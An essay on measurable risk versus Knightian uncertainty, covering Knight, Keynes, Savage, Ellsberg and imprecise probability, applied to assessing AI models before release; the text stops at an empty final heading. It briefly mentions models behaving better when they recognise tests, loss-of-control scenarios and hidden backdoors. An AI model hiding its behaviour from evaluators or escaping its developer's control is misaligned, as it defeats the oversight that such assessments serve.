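# Measurable risk and Knightian uncertainty in assessing advanced AI systems before deployment

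## Risk, Knightian uncertainty and unknown unknowns

A pre-deployment assessment is a judgement about how likely an AI system is to cause serious harm and how bad that harm would be. The developer usually makes it, sometimes with outside evaluators, to help decide whether to release the system, release it with restrictions, or hold it back. For example, a developer might have run 10,000 tests on a new language model without seeing a serious failure, and now has to decide whether to deploy it, knowing that it will answer a billion requests a day.

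Passing all 10,000 tests is some evidence that the model is safe, because a model that gave a dangerous answer to one request in a hundred would almost certainly have failed some of them. But a fault that affects one request in a million would probably not appear in the tests, and it would still occur about a thousand times a day if the model received a billion requests a day after release. The number of good answers also gives little information about some other risks. The testers chose which requests to send, and criminals will choose different ones. The model might be able to tell tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better in tests. The tests also weren't designed to detect harms that nobody had thought of.

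Engineers and regulators commonly define risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and in the simplest version they multiply the two. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million both give an expected loss of $10. Severity is often easier to estimate than probability. A power company can roughly estimate the cost of a week-long blackout without having any idea whether someone will use an AI model to cause one. The formula produces a result whether the probability was measured or guessed, so the result alone doesn't show how reliable it is.

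### Frequency and credence

People use the word "probability" for two different things. One is a frequency, a proportion in a group of cases. If 20 out of 10,000 randomly drawn requests produce a harmful answer, the frequency in that sample is 0.2%. This is an estimate of the model's failure rate, the probability that a randomly drawn request produces a harmful answer. Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) gives an example from the champagne trade. No one can say in advance which bottles will burst in the cellar, but a nearly constant share of them do, so the producer treats the loss as a fixed cost, like labour or materials, and passes it on to customers. Insurance similarly turns losses from house fires into a regular cost by pooling many owners.

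The other is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability* (1926), set aside the frequency theory to work out a logic of partial belief. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti went further and held that objective probabilities do not exist. A credence can be measured with bets. For example, someone might be offered a ticket that pays €100 if a claim is true and nothing otherwise. On de Finetti's definition, as Feduzi, Runde and Zappia explain it in *De Finetti on the Insurance of Risks and Uncertainties*, a person who thinks the ticket is worth exactly €30 has a credence of 0.3 in the claim. The claim can be about anything, including an event that will happen once or never. The developer's model either has a particular hidden fault or does not, so there is no proportion to count,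 but an engineer can still have a credence of 5% that it does.

A measured probability and a guess look the same once written down. In Knight's example, an urn holds red and black balls. One man knows only that both colours are in there, and if he has to bet, he treats the chances as even. Another has counted the balls and knows that three in four are red. A third has looked into the urn without counting and has only an impression. All three can state a number between 0 and 1 and act on it, but only the man who counted has good grounds for expecting his number to match a long run of draws.

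A risk is measurable when the possible outcomes are known and their probabilities are based on symmetry, frequencies or a model that people have reason to trust. This is narrower than the everyday sense of "risk", which covers any prospect of harm.

### Knight's three cases

Knight sorted probability judgements by how well one can group the cases they concern. In a priori probability, the cases are alike except for factors that are really indeterminate. For example, one can work out the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die from its symmetry, without throwing it. Statistical probability requires counting. An insurer cannot deduce how many buildings in a town will burn this year, so it tabulates past fires. Because no two buildings are quite alike, it also sorts them into classes and adjusts the rate by judgement.

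That leaves what Knight called estimates, for which there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". His example is a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can do some calculations, but has no record of sufficiently similar decisions from which to calculate the chance of being wrong. In his next chapter, Knight reserves the word "risk" for measurable cases and "uncertainty" for unmeasurable ones.

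Knight did not think the boundary between risk and uncertainty was sharp, although most people who speak of Knightian uncertainty have only the contrast in mind. He wrote that the difference between estimates and statistical probabilities is "a matter of degree only". He doubted that either extreme ever occurs, because no group of fire risks is perfectly uniform and no decision is completely unlike all others. Someone with loose enough standards of similarity can always find a reference class, meaning a group of past cases from which to take a frequency. The manufacturer could look up what share of factory extensions have paid off, but Knight found it hard to imagine anyone acting on that figure. He thought people relied much more on a different class, the same person's past judgements on all sorts of matters. A developer does roughly this when it trusts a forecaster with a good record.

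Knight used insurance to illustrate the range from measurable risk to uncertainty. Life insurance came close to the mathematics of dice. Fire insurance needed a good deal of judgement even after insurers had defined thousands of classes. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, worked nearer the uncertain end when they covered the chance that a coronation might not go ahead as planned, or guaranteed the weather in a place with no weather records. Knight called this almost pure guesswork, but acknowledged that if the underwriters were competent and cautious, the premiums on such one-off hazards covered the losses, because errors of judgement on unrelated matters tend to cancel.

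Chance variations cancel out only over many cases. Knight concedes that for an isolated decision, it makes no practical difference whether the probability is measurable, since the person acts on some figure either way. But he says a sensible person hardly ever regards a decision as isolated, except perhaps when a whole fortune or a life is at stake. A developer whose system handles a billion requests a day can treat a small, steady rate of mildly bad answers as a predictable loss, as a champagne producer does with burst bottles. A catastrophe is closer to Knight's isolated decision, because the developer can't average it over catastrophes that didn't happen.

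### Keynes on probabilities without numbers

*A Treatise on Probability* (1921), by the British economist John Maynard Keynes, appeared in the same year as Knight's book and reached a similar view by a different argument. Keynes treated a probability as a relation between a body of evidence and a conclusion, namely the degree of belief in the conclusion that the evidence justifies. Symmetry or a stable frequency sometimes supplies a number for it, but often nothing does, and Keynes thought that some pairs of probabilities could not even be ranked. When the barometer is high but the clouds are black, for example, he was prepared to say that rain is sometimes neither more likely than no rain, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and that a walker may as well decide about the umbrella on a whim.

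Keynes argued that an insurance premium shows only that the underwriter thinks the probability is lower than the price, so Lloyd's willingness to quote on practically anything does not show that everything has a probability. In August 1912 Lloyd's quoted 60% to cover a total loss if Woodrow Wilson won the American presidential election, 30% for Taft and 20% for Roosevelt. These add up to 110%, so a broker who sold equal amounts against all three candidates would make 10% whoever won, without believing any of the figures. The quotes also moved with demand, which has nothing to do with the candidates' chances. Keynes was still more sceptical of the reinsurance rates for the *Waratah*, a ship that disappeared in South African waters. The rate went from 75% to 83% to 78% as time passed, search vessels left port and bits of wreckage turned up, and he did not believe that reason alone could have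 fixed any of those numbers.

A court case in the same chapter shows how people can arrive at a number anyway. A newspaper ran a beauty contest in which one man was to choose 12 winners from 50 finalists, and a finalist sued because she had not had a fair opportunity to appear before him. The value of her lost chance depended on the man's taste and on how much it meant that she had come first in her district, and no one could quantify either. One of the appeal judges reasoned that 12 prizes among 50 people made the average chance about one in four. Keynes comments that the court reached its fraction by ignoring part of the evidence. That is a reasonable way to settle damages, but it is less obviously reasonable in a safety assessment, where the equivalent would be to quote a failure rate for "models of this kind" and ignore whatever is unusual about the new one.

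The most famous sentence in this tradition, "We simply do not know", comes from Keynes (1937), *The General Theory of Employment*, an article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, though it is sometimes misdated to 1921, the year of his *Treatise*. In the article, Keynes says that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. But for the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years or the obsolescence of a new invention, he saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability. Because people still have to act, he argued, they behave as though they had done the calculation. They treat the present as a better guide to the future than experience warrants, assume that current opinion has summed up the prospects correctly, and copy the majority. A developer who expects the next model to be harmless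 because the last one was, and because competitors are releasing theirs, is doing at least the first and last of these.

### What Knight denied

Economists still disagree about what Knight meant. On the familiar reading, uncertainty is the condition in which people have no probabilities at all. An easy reply is that people reveal degrees of belief whenever they choose, so one can treat them as having a probability for everything, and uncertainty in Knight's sense disappears. Milton Friedman, who succeeded Knight as the leading figure of the Chicago school of economics, made this argument. SUERF's *radical uncertainty* quotes him as saying that he did not believe Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty was valid.

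LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, argued that replies like Friedman's don't refute Knight, because he never denied that people have subjective probabilities. They said he used "uncertainty" to mean situations in which insurance markets collapse. That can happen through moral hazard, when people with cover take less care, or through adverse selection, when the people most likely to claim are the keenest to buy. The SUERF essay scornfully dismisses this reading as rewriting history to make Knight mean something other than what he plainly said.

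In *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, Langlois and Cosgel (1993) thought that Knight was concerned less with insurance than with whether anyone can classify the possible outcomes. They compared this with the market for used cars, where sellers know better than buyers which cars are bad ones, or "lemons", but everyone agrees on what a lemon is. Under Knight's uncertainty, people lack such agreed categories. His business man has to work out what might happen before he can ask how likely it is, which is how Langlois and Cosgel understand Knight's phrase "an estimate of an estimate".

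Knight's text partly supports both sides. LeRoy and Singell are right that he accepted subjective probabilities. He says that one can hardly overemphasise the fact that people make a judgement of probability in such cases, and that their confidence in an opinion affects what they do as much as the opinion itself. He calls it meaningless to treat the result as an objective probability. He also grants that uniqueness alone does not make a hazard uninsurable, and he does bring in moral hazard. But he describes the typical business risk as "uninsurable (because unmeasurable and this because unclassifiable)", which makes the failure of insurance a consequence of uncertainty and not its definition. That favours Langlois and Cosgel, although when Knight writes of classifying "instances" he often seems to mean grouping similar cases, as a fire insurer does, rather than listing everything that could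 happen. The debate continues. Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024), in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, re-examined his published and unpublished writings and found a theory that combines real indeterminism in the world with partial knowledge and subjective belief.

An assessor of AI systems can leave most of this open. Whichever reading is right, people facing Knightian uncertainty can produce a number if pressed, but they may have very little evidence for it. It is enough to define Knightian uncertainty as a situation in which the assessor can name the possible outcomes but has no grounded probability to give them. De Finetti rejected Knight's distinction in theory but, as Feduzi and colleagues report, also suggested that what Knight called risks are the cases in which different people's valuations are close together. As a rough practical test, if well-informed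 people looking at the same evidence give probabilities of 1% and 40%, the evidence does not determine the probability.

### Bounded uncertainty, pure uncertainty and ignorance

An assessor who cannot justify a single number for a probability may still know something about it. Keynes thought that many probabilities without a numerical value could still be placed between numerical limits, which suggests a scale from measurable risk to Knightian uncertainty. If an assessor can say only that the chance of a harm lies between 1.9% and 2%, the risk is measurable for any practical purpose. With limits of 1% and 20%, the uncertainty is bounded but substantial. With limits of 1% and 99%, it is close to pure Knightian uncertainty, in which the evidence excludes almost nothing. A range used in place of a single number is called an imprecise probability.

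Professionals treat a range of probabilities differently from a single estimate. Feduzi and colleagues describe a study in which Cabantous (2007) asked 78 French actuaries to set premiums for hazards such as a pollution accident. In one version, studies had established the probability precisely, at 0.002. In another, the experts agreed on a range from 0.001 to 0.003, with 0.002 as the average. In the third, one group of experts said 0.001 and another said 0.003. The actuaries charged more when the probability was vague or in dispute, although averaging the figures would have given the same premium in all three versions. They had a sound business reason, because an error in the estimate affects every policy at once and so does not cancel out.

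The width of the range matters less to a decision than whether the best choice changes within it. If releasing a model would be worthwhile even at the top of the range, the developer does not need to know where in the range the true value lies. If the best choice does change within the range, the true value matters, and under pure uncertainty the developer may have to use a rule that needs no probabilities, such as maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

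All of this assumes that the assessor has listed the outcome. Ignorance means that an outcome is missing from the list, so nobody has asked how probable it is. Such outcomes are commonly called unknown unknowns. If the assessment were a spreadsheet with one row for each harm, the probability cell would hold a range under bounded uncertainty and be blank under pure uncertainty, while an unknown unknown would have no row at all.

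Ignorance of a possible outcome cannot be represented as a probability range from 0 to 1, because a range has to be assigned to a specified outcome. Leaving outcomes off the list also distorts the probabilities of those on it, because they should add up to 1 only if the list is complete. Knight said that turning uncertainty into a fixed cost requires knowing all the alternative possibilities and the probability of each. He also made a small allowance for ignorance. At the end of a list of ways in which people differ in facing uncertainty, he added, "for completeness", events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them could hardly be called an error of judgement.

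Whether an outcome is unknown depends on who is assessing it. The developer's safety team may not have listed a type of fraud that any bank's security department could describe in detail. The team can fill that kind of gap by asking people with other expertise. Outcomes that nobody has identified are harder to address.

### Four harms in one assessment

In its own assessment, the developer might measure how often the model refuses requests for help with a crime. Its staff collect several thousand such requests, send them to the model and count the refusals. This is statistical probability in Knight's sense, and the refusal rate is a measurable risk as long as the cases counted resemble the cases to come. Fire insurance depends on the same condition. For a model, it means that the input distribution, or how often each kind of request arrives, should be similar in testing and in use.

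Assessors also worry about deliberate misuse. Suppose they have found that one attempt in a thousand gets past the safeguards. To estimate the number of successful attacks, they also need the number of attempts, which they don't know. With 100 attempts a month, they would expect one success every ten months; with a million, they would expect 1,000 a month. Even if the measured success rate is right, the expected number of successes is uncertain by a factor of 10,000 because the number of attempts is. Unlike the odds on a die, the success rate may also change, because attackers tell one another what worked. This uncertainty is bounded, and better information about attackers might narrow the bounds.

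Loss of control is a scenario in which a future model acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop or correct it. The present model's assessment may need to cover it because that model will help to build later ones. Loss of control is not an unknown unknown, since people have described it at length, but there is no set of past cases from which to calculate how often a catastrophic version occurs. One could borrow a reference class from software failures, misbehaviour by earlier models or the history of new technologies, but each would give a different answer, so the estimate would depend mostly on which was chosen. Thoughtful people assign very different probabilities to this outcome. By both de Finetti's test and Knight's, it is close to pure Knightian uncertainty.

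The last item is a harm that no one has described. No one can give an example, because writing it down would make it an ordinary row with a blank cell. The developer can record only a general suspicion that the list is incomplete.

So a single assessment can contain measurable risk, Knightian uncertainty and ignorance. The 10,000 clean tests provide good evidence about the refusal rate, some evidence about misuse through the attack methods the testers tried, and very little about loss of control. If the developer reduced the whole assessment to one overall probability of serious harm, that figure would combine a measured frequency, a guess from within a wide range, the credence of one person or committee, and an implicit zero for every risk the assessment doesn't list.

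### How a case changes category

None of these labels is permanent. An unknown unknown becomes a matter of Knightian uncertainty as soon as somebody thinks of it, and it can become a measurable risk once enough similar cases have accumulated. Fire insurers went through part of this process, and Knight remarked in 1921 that they had only rather recently begun to group buildings into fairly uniform classes and measure the chance of loss in a particular case. An AI developer can accumulate cases faster, since a month of use supplies some thirty billion requests. A misuse rate that was guesswork at release may be reasonably well measured after that month, provided the developer has a way of noticing misuse.

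A measurable risk can also become uncertain. The developer may retrain the model, so that the old refusal rate describes only the earlier version. Someone may publish a new method of attack. Testers may discover that the model can recognise their tests, in which case a failure rate that seemed reliable may be only a lower bound on the rate in use. Keynes noticed that more evidence can make a probability impossible to calculate. His example was the historian Edward Gibbon, who used tables of vital statistics to calculate precisely how long he could expect to live. If a doctor had then examined him, Keynes observed, Gibbon's prospects would have looked better or worse than the tables implied, but he could no longer have calculated them to within a day or a week, because the tables did not account for what the doctor had found.

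The evidence that would most help a developer turn its uncertainties into measurable risks comes from real use, and most of it arrives only after release. This is tolerable for harms that are small, frequent and reversible, and a limited release to a few users can supply some of the evidence early. If a harm is irreversible, however, the first recorded case may come too late to be useful.

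## Must a rational assessor have a probability for everything?

Friedman's objection to Knight is part of a wider Bayesian case. Bayesians represent every uncertain belief as a probability and revise it as evidence comes in. On their view, anyone who chooses consistently behaves as if they had a probability for every outcome that matters, so Knightian uncertainty is not a separate condition from measurable risk. One argument for this is about betting, and another, by the statistician Leonard Savage, is about preferences in general.

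### The sure-loss argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets on which one side loses whatever happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the danger only in passing, and people still disagree about what he meant to prove with it. De Finetti made it central by defining credences as betting prices. A detailed version of the argument has four premises:

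1. A person's credence in a claim is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true.
2. If these prices break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can put together a set of tickets, each at the person's own price, on which the person is certain to lose.
3. If the prices obey the rules, no bookmaker can do this.
4. It is irrational to have credences that expose one to a certain loss when other credences would not.

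It follows that credences should obey the rules of probability. Every credence must be between 0 and 1, and a claim that is certain to be true gets 1. If two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their credences.

The simplest violation is to be 51% confident that a model has a fault and also 51% confident that it doesn't. Someone with those beliefs would pay $1.02 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay $1. A more likely mistake is to estimate a total separately from its parts. Suppose an assessor puts 20% on misuse causing the year's first serious incident and 10% on a malfunction causing it, but on another day puts 40% on either one causing it. A bookmaker trades tickets that pay $100 if the stated cause is correct. He sells the assessor the "either cause" ticket for $40 and buys the two separate tickets from the assessor for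 $20 and $10. The assessor loses $10 whatever happens during the year.

| What happens | Net price of the tickets | Assessor collects | Assessor pays out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse causes the first incident | −$10 | $100 | $100 | −$10 |
| A malfunction causes it | −$10 | $100 | $100 | −$10 |
| Neither causes an incident | −$10 | $0 | $0 | −$10 |

One objection is that nobody will offer the assessor these bets, and the assessor could refuse them anyway. A careless bookmaker might even take the wrong side and guarantee the assessor a profit. Ramsey and de Finetti had a better answer than the threat of losing money. They argued that such credences are a kind of inconsistency. The "either cause" ticket pays exactly what the two separate tickets pay together, so the assessor has put two prices on the same thing. This matters even without a bookmaker, because if the developer's limit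 were 35%, the model would pass when the assessor listed the causes separately and fail when the assessor lumped them together.

The argument's weaker point is its premise about prices. What someone would pay for a ticket can differ from what their beliefs alone would suggest. A ticket that pays $100 if humanity dies out is worth nothing to its holder, however likely extinction is, because no one could collect. The premise also assumes that a person would buy and sell a ticket at the same price. Someone might buy a ticket for $10 or less, sell it for $40 or more, and refuse to trade in between, without exposing themselves to a certain loss. The argument shows what a person's prices should be like if they have a single price for every ticket, but not that they must have one.

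### What Savage proved

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives a person's probabilities and utilities together from their preferences. Utilities are numbers for how much the person values each outcome. As *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains, Ramsey and de Finetti had taken the value of money for granted and derived probabilities from bets, while the game theorists John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had taken probabilities for granted and derived utilities.

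His theory, in the summary given by *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018), has possible states of the world, consequences, and acts, which are functions from states to consequences. Releasing a model is an act that leads to revenue if the model is sound and to harm if it has a dangerous fault. Savage then lays down postulates about preferences between acts. The main ones, in plain words, are these:

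- For any two acts, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent, and the preferences don't run in circles. The part about every pair is called completeness.
- If two acts have the same consequence in some state, the choice between them doesn't depend on what that consequence is. Savage called this the sure-thing principle. If two monitoring systems perform identically when nobody attacks, for example, the developer should choose between them by how they perform under attack.
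- If a person would rather stake a small prize on one event than on another, they would also rather stake a large prize on it.
- A person doesn't choose an act that is worse than another in some states and better in none.

Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy the postulates, along with a few technical conditions, acts as if they had exactly one probability for every event and a utility for every consequence, and always chose the act with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the utilities an act might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The person needn't have any numbers in mind. For example, an assessor might be offered a prize either if a model fails or if a ball drawn at random from an urn is red, where three of the urn's 100 balls are red. If the assessor is indifferent between the two bets, an observer can infer that the assessor's probability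 of failure is 3%.

This is the strongest support for Friedman's view. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg granted that if people's bets were orderly enough, much or all of what Knight called unmeasurable "would have succumbed to measurement".

The result depends on the postulates, though, and completeness is more doubtful than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that completeness is trivially true if a preference is just a disposition to choose, because a person who has to choose will choose something. But if a preference is a judgement that one option is better, a person may not have made that judgement. The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes being indifferent, which means having decided that two options are equally good, from being undecided. The two can lead to different behaviour. If a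 developer is indifferent between releasing two models, an extra $1,000 of revenue from one of them should be enough to make it choose that one. If it is undecided because it can't compare their dangers, the $1,000 will probably leave it undecided.

### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg attacked the sure-thing principle, which Savage had thought almost everyone would accept. In Ellsberg's example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. A person chooses between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV, on one ball to be drawn at random.

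| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer I to II and IV to III, choosing the bet whose chances they know both times. Bet I wins on exactly 30 balls, while II wins on anywhere from none to 60. Bet IV wins on exactly 60, while III wins on anywhere from 30 to 90.

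No set of probabilities fits these choices. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be a person's probabilities for red, black and yellow. If they prefer I to II because they expect more from it, *r* must be greater than *b*. If they prefer IV to III, *b* + *y* must be greater than *r* + *y*. Subtracting *y* from both sides makes *b* greater than *r*, which contradicts the first result. Neither the size of the prize nor the person's attitude to gambling matters, since every bet pays either the prize or nothing. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because the two bets in each pair pay the same on yellow, and the pairs differ only in that shared payment.

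Ellsberg tried these problems on colleagues but did not run a controlled experiment. Some, including the economist Paul Samuelson, stuck to the postulates. Others broke them cheerfully, and the statistician Howard Raiffa tended to break them and feel guilty about it. Many stood by their choices even after learning that they conflicted with the postulates, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him. In a version with two urns, most people also preferred to draw from one with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they were betting on. This contradicts Knight, who had expected someone who knew nothing about an urn's proportions to act as though the chances were even.

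Later experiments found the same pattern in many subjects, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions some that found it less common than usually supposed. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggested a less radical explanation. People may carry over a habit from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet usually knows something the other party doesn't. A person who suspects that the urn is rigged can avoid the unknown bets both times and still be a good Bayesian. An assessor also has some reason to be suspicious, since attackers look for inputs on which a model fails.

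Ellsberg thought people were responding to something besides the payoffs and their likelihood, which he called ambiguity. Ambiguity depends on how much information a person has, how reliable it is and whether it conflicts. A choice isn't rational just because it is popular, and Ellsberg didn't claim it was. But he did show that consistent, reflective people can behave in a way that no probabilities describe. So the claim that every assessor who chooses consistently has probabilities is true only if consistency means obeying Savage's postulates.

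### Two models with the same average

Suppose a developer can release one of two models. Long experience has shown that the first fails on 1 in 1,000 requests. For the second, the developer knows only that the failure rate is between 0 and 2 in 1,000. Someone offers $100 if the next answer is a failure and asks which model to draw it from. They then make the same offer for an answer that is not a failure, and ask again. A person who picks the first model both times has made Ellsberg's choice. The first model can't be both more likely to fail than the second and more likely not to fail.

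The developer may still have an ordinary Bayesian reason to release the first model, without any special theory of ambiguity. If every rate within the second model's range is equally likely, the probability that its next answer is a failure is also 1 in 1,000, so the two models are equally risky for a single request. Over a million requests, the first model will produce about 1,000 failures, almost certainly between 900 and 1,100. The second could produce anywhere from almost none to 2,000, because an error in the estimated rate affects every request. If the developer has enough staff to deal with only 1,200 failures, it should prefer the first model.

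A Bayesian can also represent how much evidence lies behind each estimate by how much new results would change it. If the second model passed 1,000 tests in a row, its estimated failure rate would fall from 1 to about 0.7 in 1,000. If it failed its first test, the estimate would rise to 1.3 in 1,000. The same results would hardly affect the estimate for the first model. This is a good reply to the complaint that a single probability hides the difference between knowledge and guesswork, but it doesn't explain why anyone would prefer the first model in both of the $100 bets.

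### Why equal probabilities depend on the list

That calculation assumed that every rate from 0 to 2 in 1,000 was equally likely, only because nothing was known to favour one over another. This is the principle of insufficient reason, or principle of indifference. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities, so it is a less neutral way to turn ignorance into probabilities than it can seem.

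If an assessor knows only that the next serious incident will come from misuse or a malfunction, the principle of indifference gives each a probability of one half. If the assessor divides misuse into fraud, cyberattack and biological misuse, the principle gives each of the four possibilities a probability of one quarter. The total probability of misuse then rises from 50% to 75%, even though the assessor has learned nothing new.

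The same happens with quantities. Suppose a model's failure rate is somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and the developer wants to know the chance that it fails more often than once in 2,000 requests. If all failure rates in that range are equally likely, the chance is about 51%. But the developer could instead consider the average number of requests per failure, which lies between 1,000 and 100,000. If all values in that range are equally likely, the chance is about 1%. Statisticians can get the same answer from both descriptions by making each tenfold range equally likely, which gives a chance of about 15%. That may well be the most sensible choice of the three, but it is an additional assumption that doesn't follow from the developer's ignorance. Climate scientists face the same problem when they describe ice in clouds, because they can use either how long it stays there or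 how fast it falls, and a distribution that is neutral about one isn't neutral about the other.

The philosopher Jon Williamson, who defends a version of the principle, replies that the choice of description already reflects some of the assessor's evidence. This is sometimes true, as with a die, where the six faces are the natural division because the die is symmetrical, and someone can check that by measuring it. With a new model there may be nothing comparable to check.

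### Sets of probabilities

An assessor who can't justify a choice between 51%, 15% and 1% might keep all three, which is the basic idea of imprecise probability. The assessor's state of belief is then the set of all probability distributions that the evidence doesn't rule out. Philosophers often picture this set as a committee whose members each have a precise opinion about everything. The assessor has an ordinary probability for a claim if all the members agree on it, and a range if they don't.

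Several people arrived at this idea in different ways. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that it can be rational to make no definite probability judgement, because the evidence would make any definite number arbitrary. The economist Truman Bewley kept most of Savage's approach but dropped completeness, so that a person can have no preference between two acts when the two rank differently under different members of the set. In the statistician Peter Walley's theory, as *Uncertainty measures* (Cuzzolin, 2021) explains, a gamble has a highest acceptable buying price and a separate lowest acceptable selling price, and de Finetti's single price is the special case in which the two are equal. A person with two prices can avoid a sure loss just as well as a person with one.

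For Ellsberg's urn, every member of the committee gives red a probability of one third, while their probabilities for black range from 0 to two thirds. Every member therefore gives bet IV a two-thirds chance of winning, but their chances for bet III range from one third to 1. A cautious person can sensibly prefer IV, although the set of probabilities alone doesn't determine the choice, and people have proposed several rules for making it.

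The assessor updates the set by applying Bayes' rule to each member. Suppose the assessor's probability that a model has a hidden fault ranges from 10% to 40%. A detector then gives an alarm, which it does 80% of the time when there is a fault and 10% of the time when there isn't. The update raises the lower end of the range from 10% to 47% and the upper end from 40% to 84%.

This procedure fails when the assessor starts from complete ignorance. If the range starts at 0 to 100%, it stays there however many alarms go off, because some member always started with an opinion extreme enough to end up at any given final opinion. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley accepted that one can't expect to learn anything from a completely empty starting point, but noted that a nearly empty one works much better. With a range of 1% to 99%, three independent alarms from the detector would raise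 the lower limit to 84%. Susanna Rinard has argued that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Either way, the assessor has to exclude some probabilities before seeing the evidence, and starting at 1% instead of 0.1% may be as hard to justify as a single number was.

A range can be wide because there is little evidence, or because there is a lot of evidence that conflicts, as when two equally reliable experts say opposite things. An assessor who reports "1% to 40%" should therefore say which reason applies.

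### When evidence widens the range

Evidence can widen a range of probabilities when one would expect it to narrow the range. This is called dilation, and the philosopher Roger White used a puzzle to show how it can happen. In one version, an assessor has no idea whether a model contains a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, so their probability ranges from 0 to 100%. A colleague who knows the truth paints over the markings on a fair coin so that the assessor can't tell which side is heads, then writes the true answer ("backdoor" or "no backdoor") on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. Before the toss, the assessor's probability of heads is exactly 50%.

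The coin lands with "backdoor" facing up. That side is heads if there is a backdoor and tails if there isn't. So the probability of heads must now equal the probability of a backdoor, which ranges from 0 to 100%. The same would have happened if "no backdoor" had come up. The assessor therefore knew in advance that looking at the coin would replace a precise probability of heads with no opinion at all.

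White thought this showed that something was wrong with imprecise probability, since the word on the coin seems irrelevant to how it landed. But the word is irrelevant only to someone who thinks a backdoor is exactly as likely as not. Someone 90% sure of a backdoor would become 90% sure of heads, and someone 10% sure would become 10% sure. Each member of the committee updates this way from their own probability, so the word is relevant, but the assessor doesn't know in which direction.

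White also argued that if people know they will believe something tomorrow whatever they learn, they should believe it today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the two possible outcomes leave the assessor in different states, even though the range for heads is the same in both. After "backdoor" comes up, every member of the committee ties heads to the presence of a backdoor, and after "no backdoor" every member ties it to the absence of one. The range summarizes the set but leaves out these connections.

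Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, examined whether one could avoid dilation by changing the updating rule or by excluding the sets that lead to it. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, showed that people can rationally lose opinions as they gather evidence under a much broader class of theories, so the effect isn't peculiar to sets of probabilities. These replies weaken the objection from dilation, but it can still be a practical problem for anyone whose job is to commission tests. A standard Bayesian never expects free information to make a decision worse. This guarantee can fail for someone with a set of probabilities, and some cautious decision rules even require paying to avoid relevant information.

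### Elga's two bets

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) gives the best-known argument that credences should be precise, or "sharp". Elga asks how someone without an exact probability is supposed to act. He admits that the opposite view is tempting, because if a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, it seems absurd to have an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste.

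Elga imagines a person who is offered two bets on a claim, one right after the other, and knows about both in advance. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both. A person with a sharp credence never would, because bet A is attractive at any credence below 60% and bet B at any credence above 40%. If a person's credence instead ranges from 10% to 80%, the expected value of bet A runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Each bet seems optional on its own, so the person may turn down both and miss out on a certain $5.

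Elga considers several ways out and rejects them all. One is to evaluate every bet at the midpoint of the range, here 45%, but then the person might as well have a sharp credence of 45%. Another is to say that refusing bet A commits the person to accepting bet B. Elga replies that someone who cares only about money faces the same possible gains and losses from bet B whether or not they were offered bet A earlier, so the earlier refusal shouldn't matter.

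In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga acknowledged that he had missed a possibility. A person who looks ahead and always chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest will take both bets. They can see that if they take bet A, they will then take bet B as well, because this turns a possible loss into a certain $5, and that if they refuse bet A, they will refuse bet B and end up with nothing. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defended this rule against Elga's argument, though the rule can require paying to avoid information. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply more generally that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong.

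Elga's original claim that no acceptable rule exists is therefore too strong, but his example is still a useful warning. A developer might consider two safety projects with the same costs and benefits as bets A and B. If it discusses them at separate meetings, finds that the evidence doesn't clearly favour either, and rejects each in turn, it has passed up a certain gain. People who use ranges need to look at their decisions together to avoid this mistake. Using single numbers prevents it, which is an advantage even when the numbers are partly made up.

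### Having a number and having grounds for it

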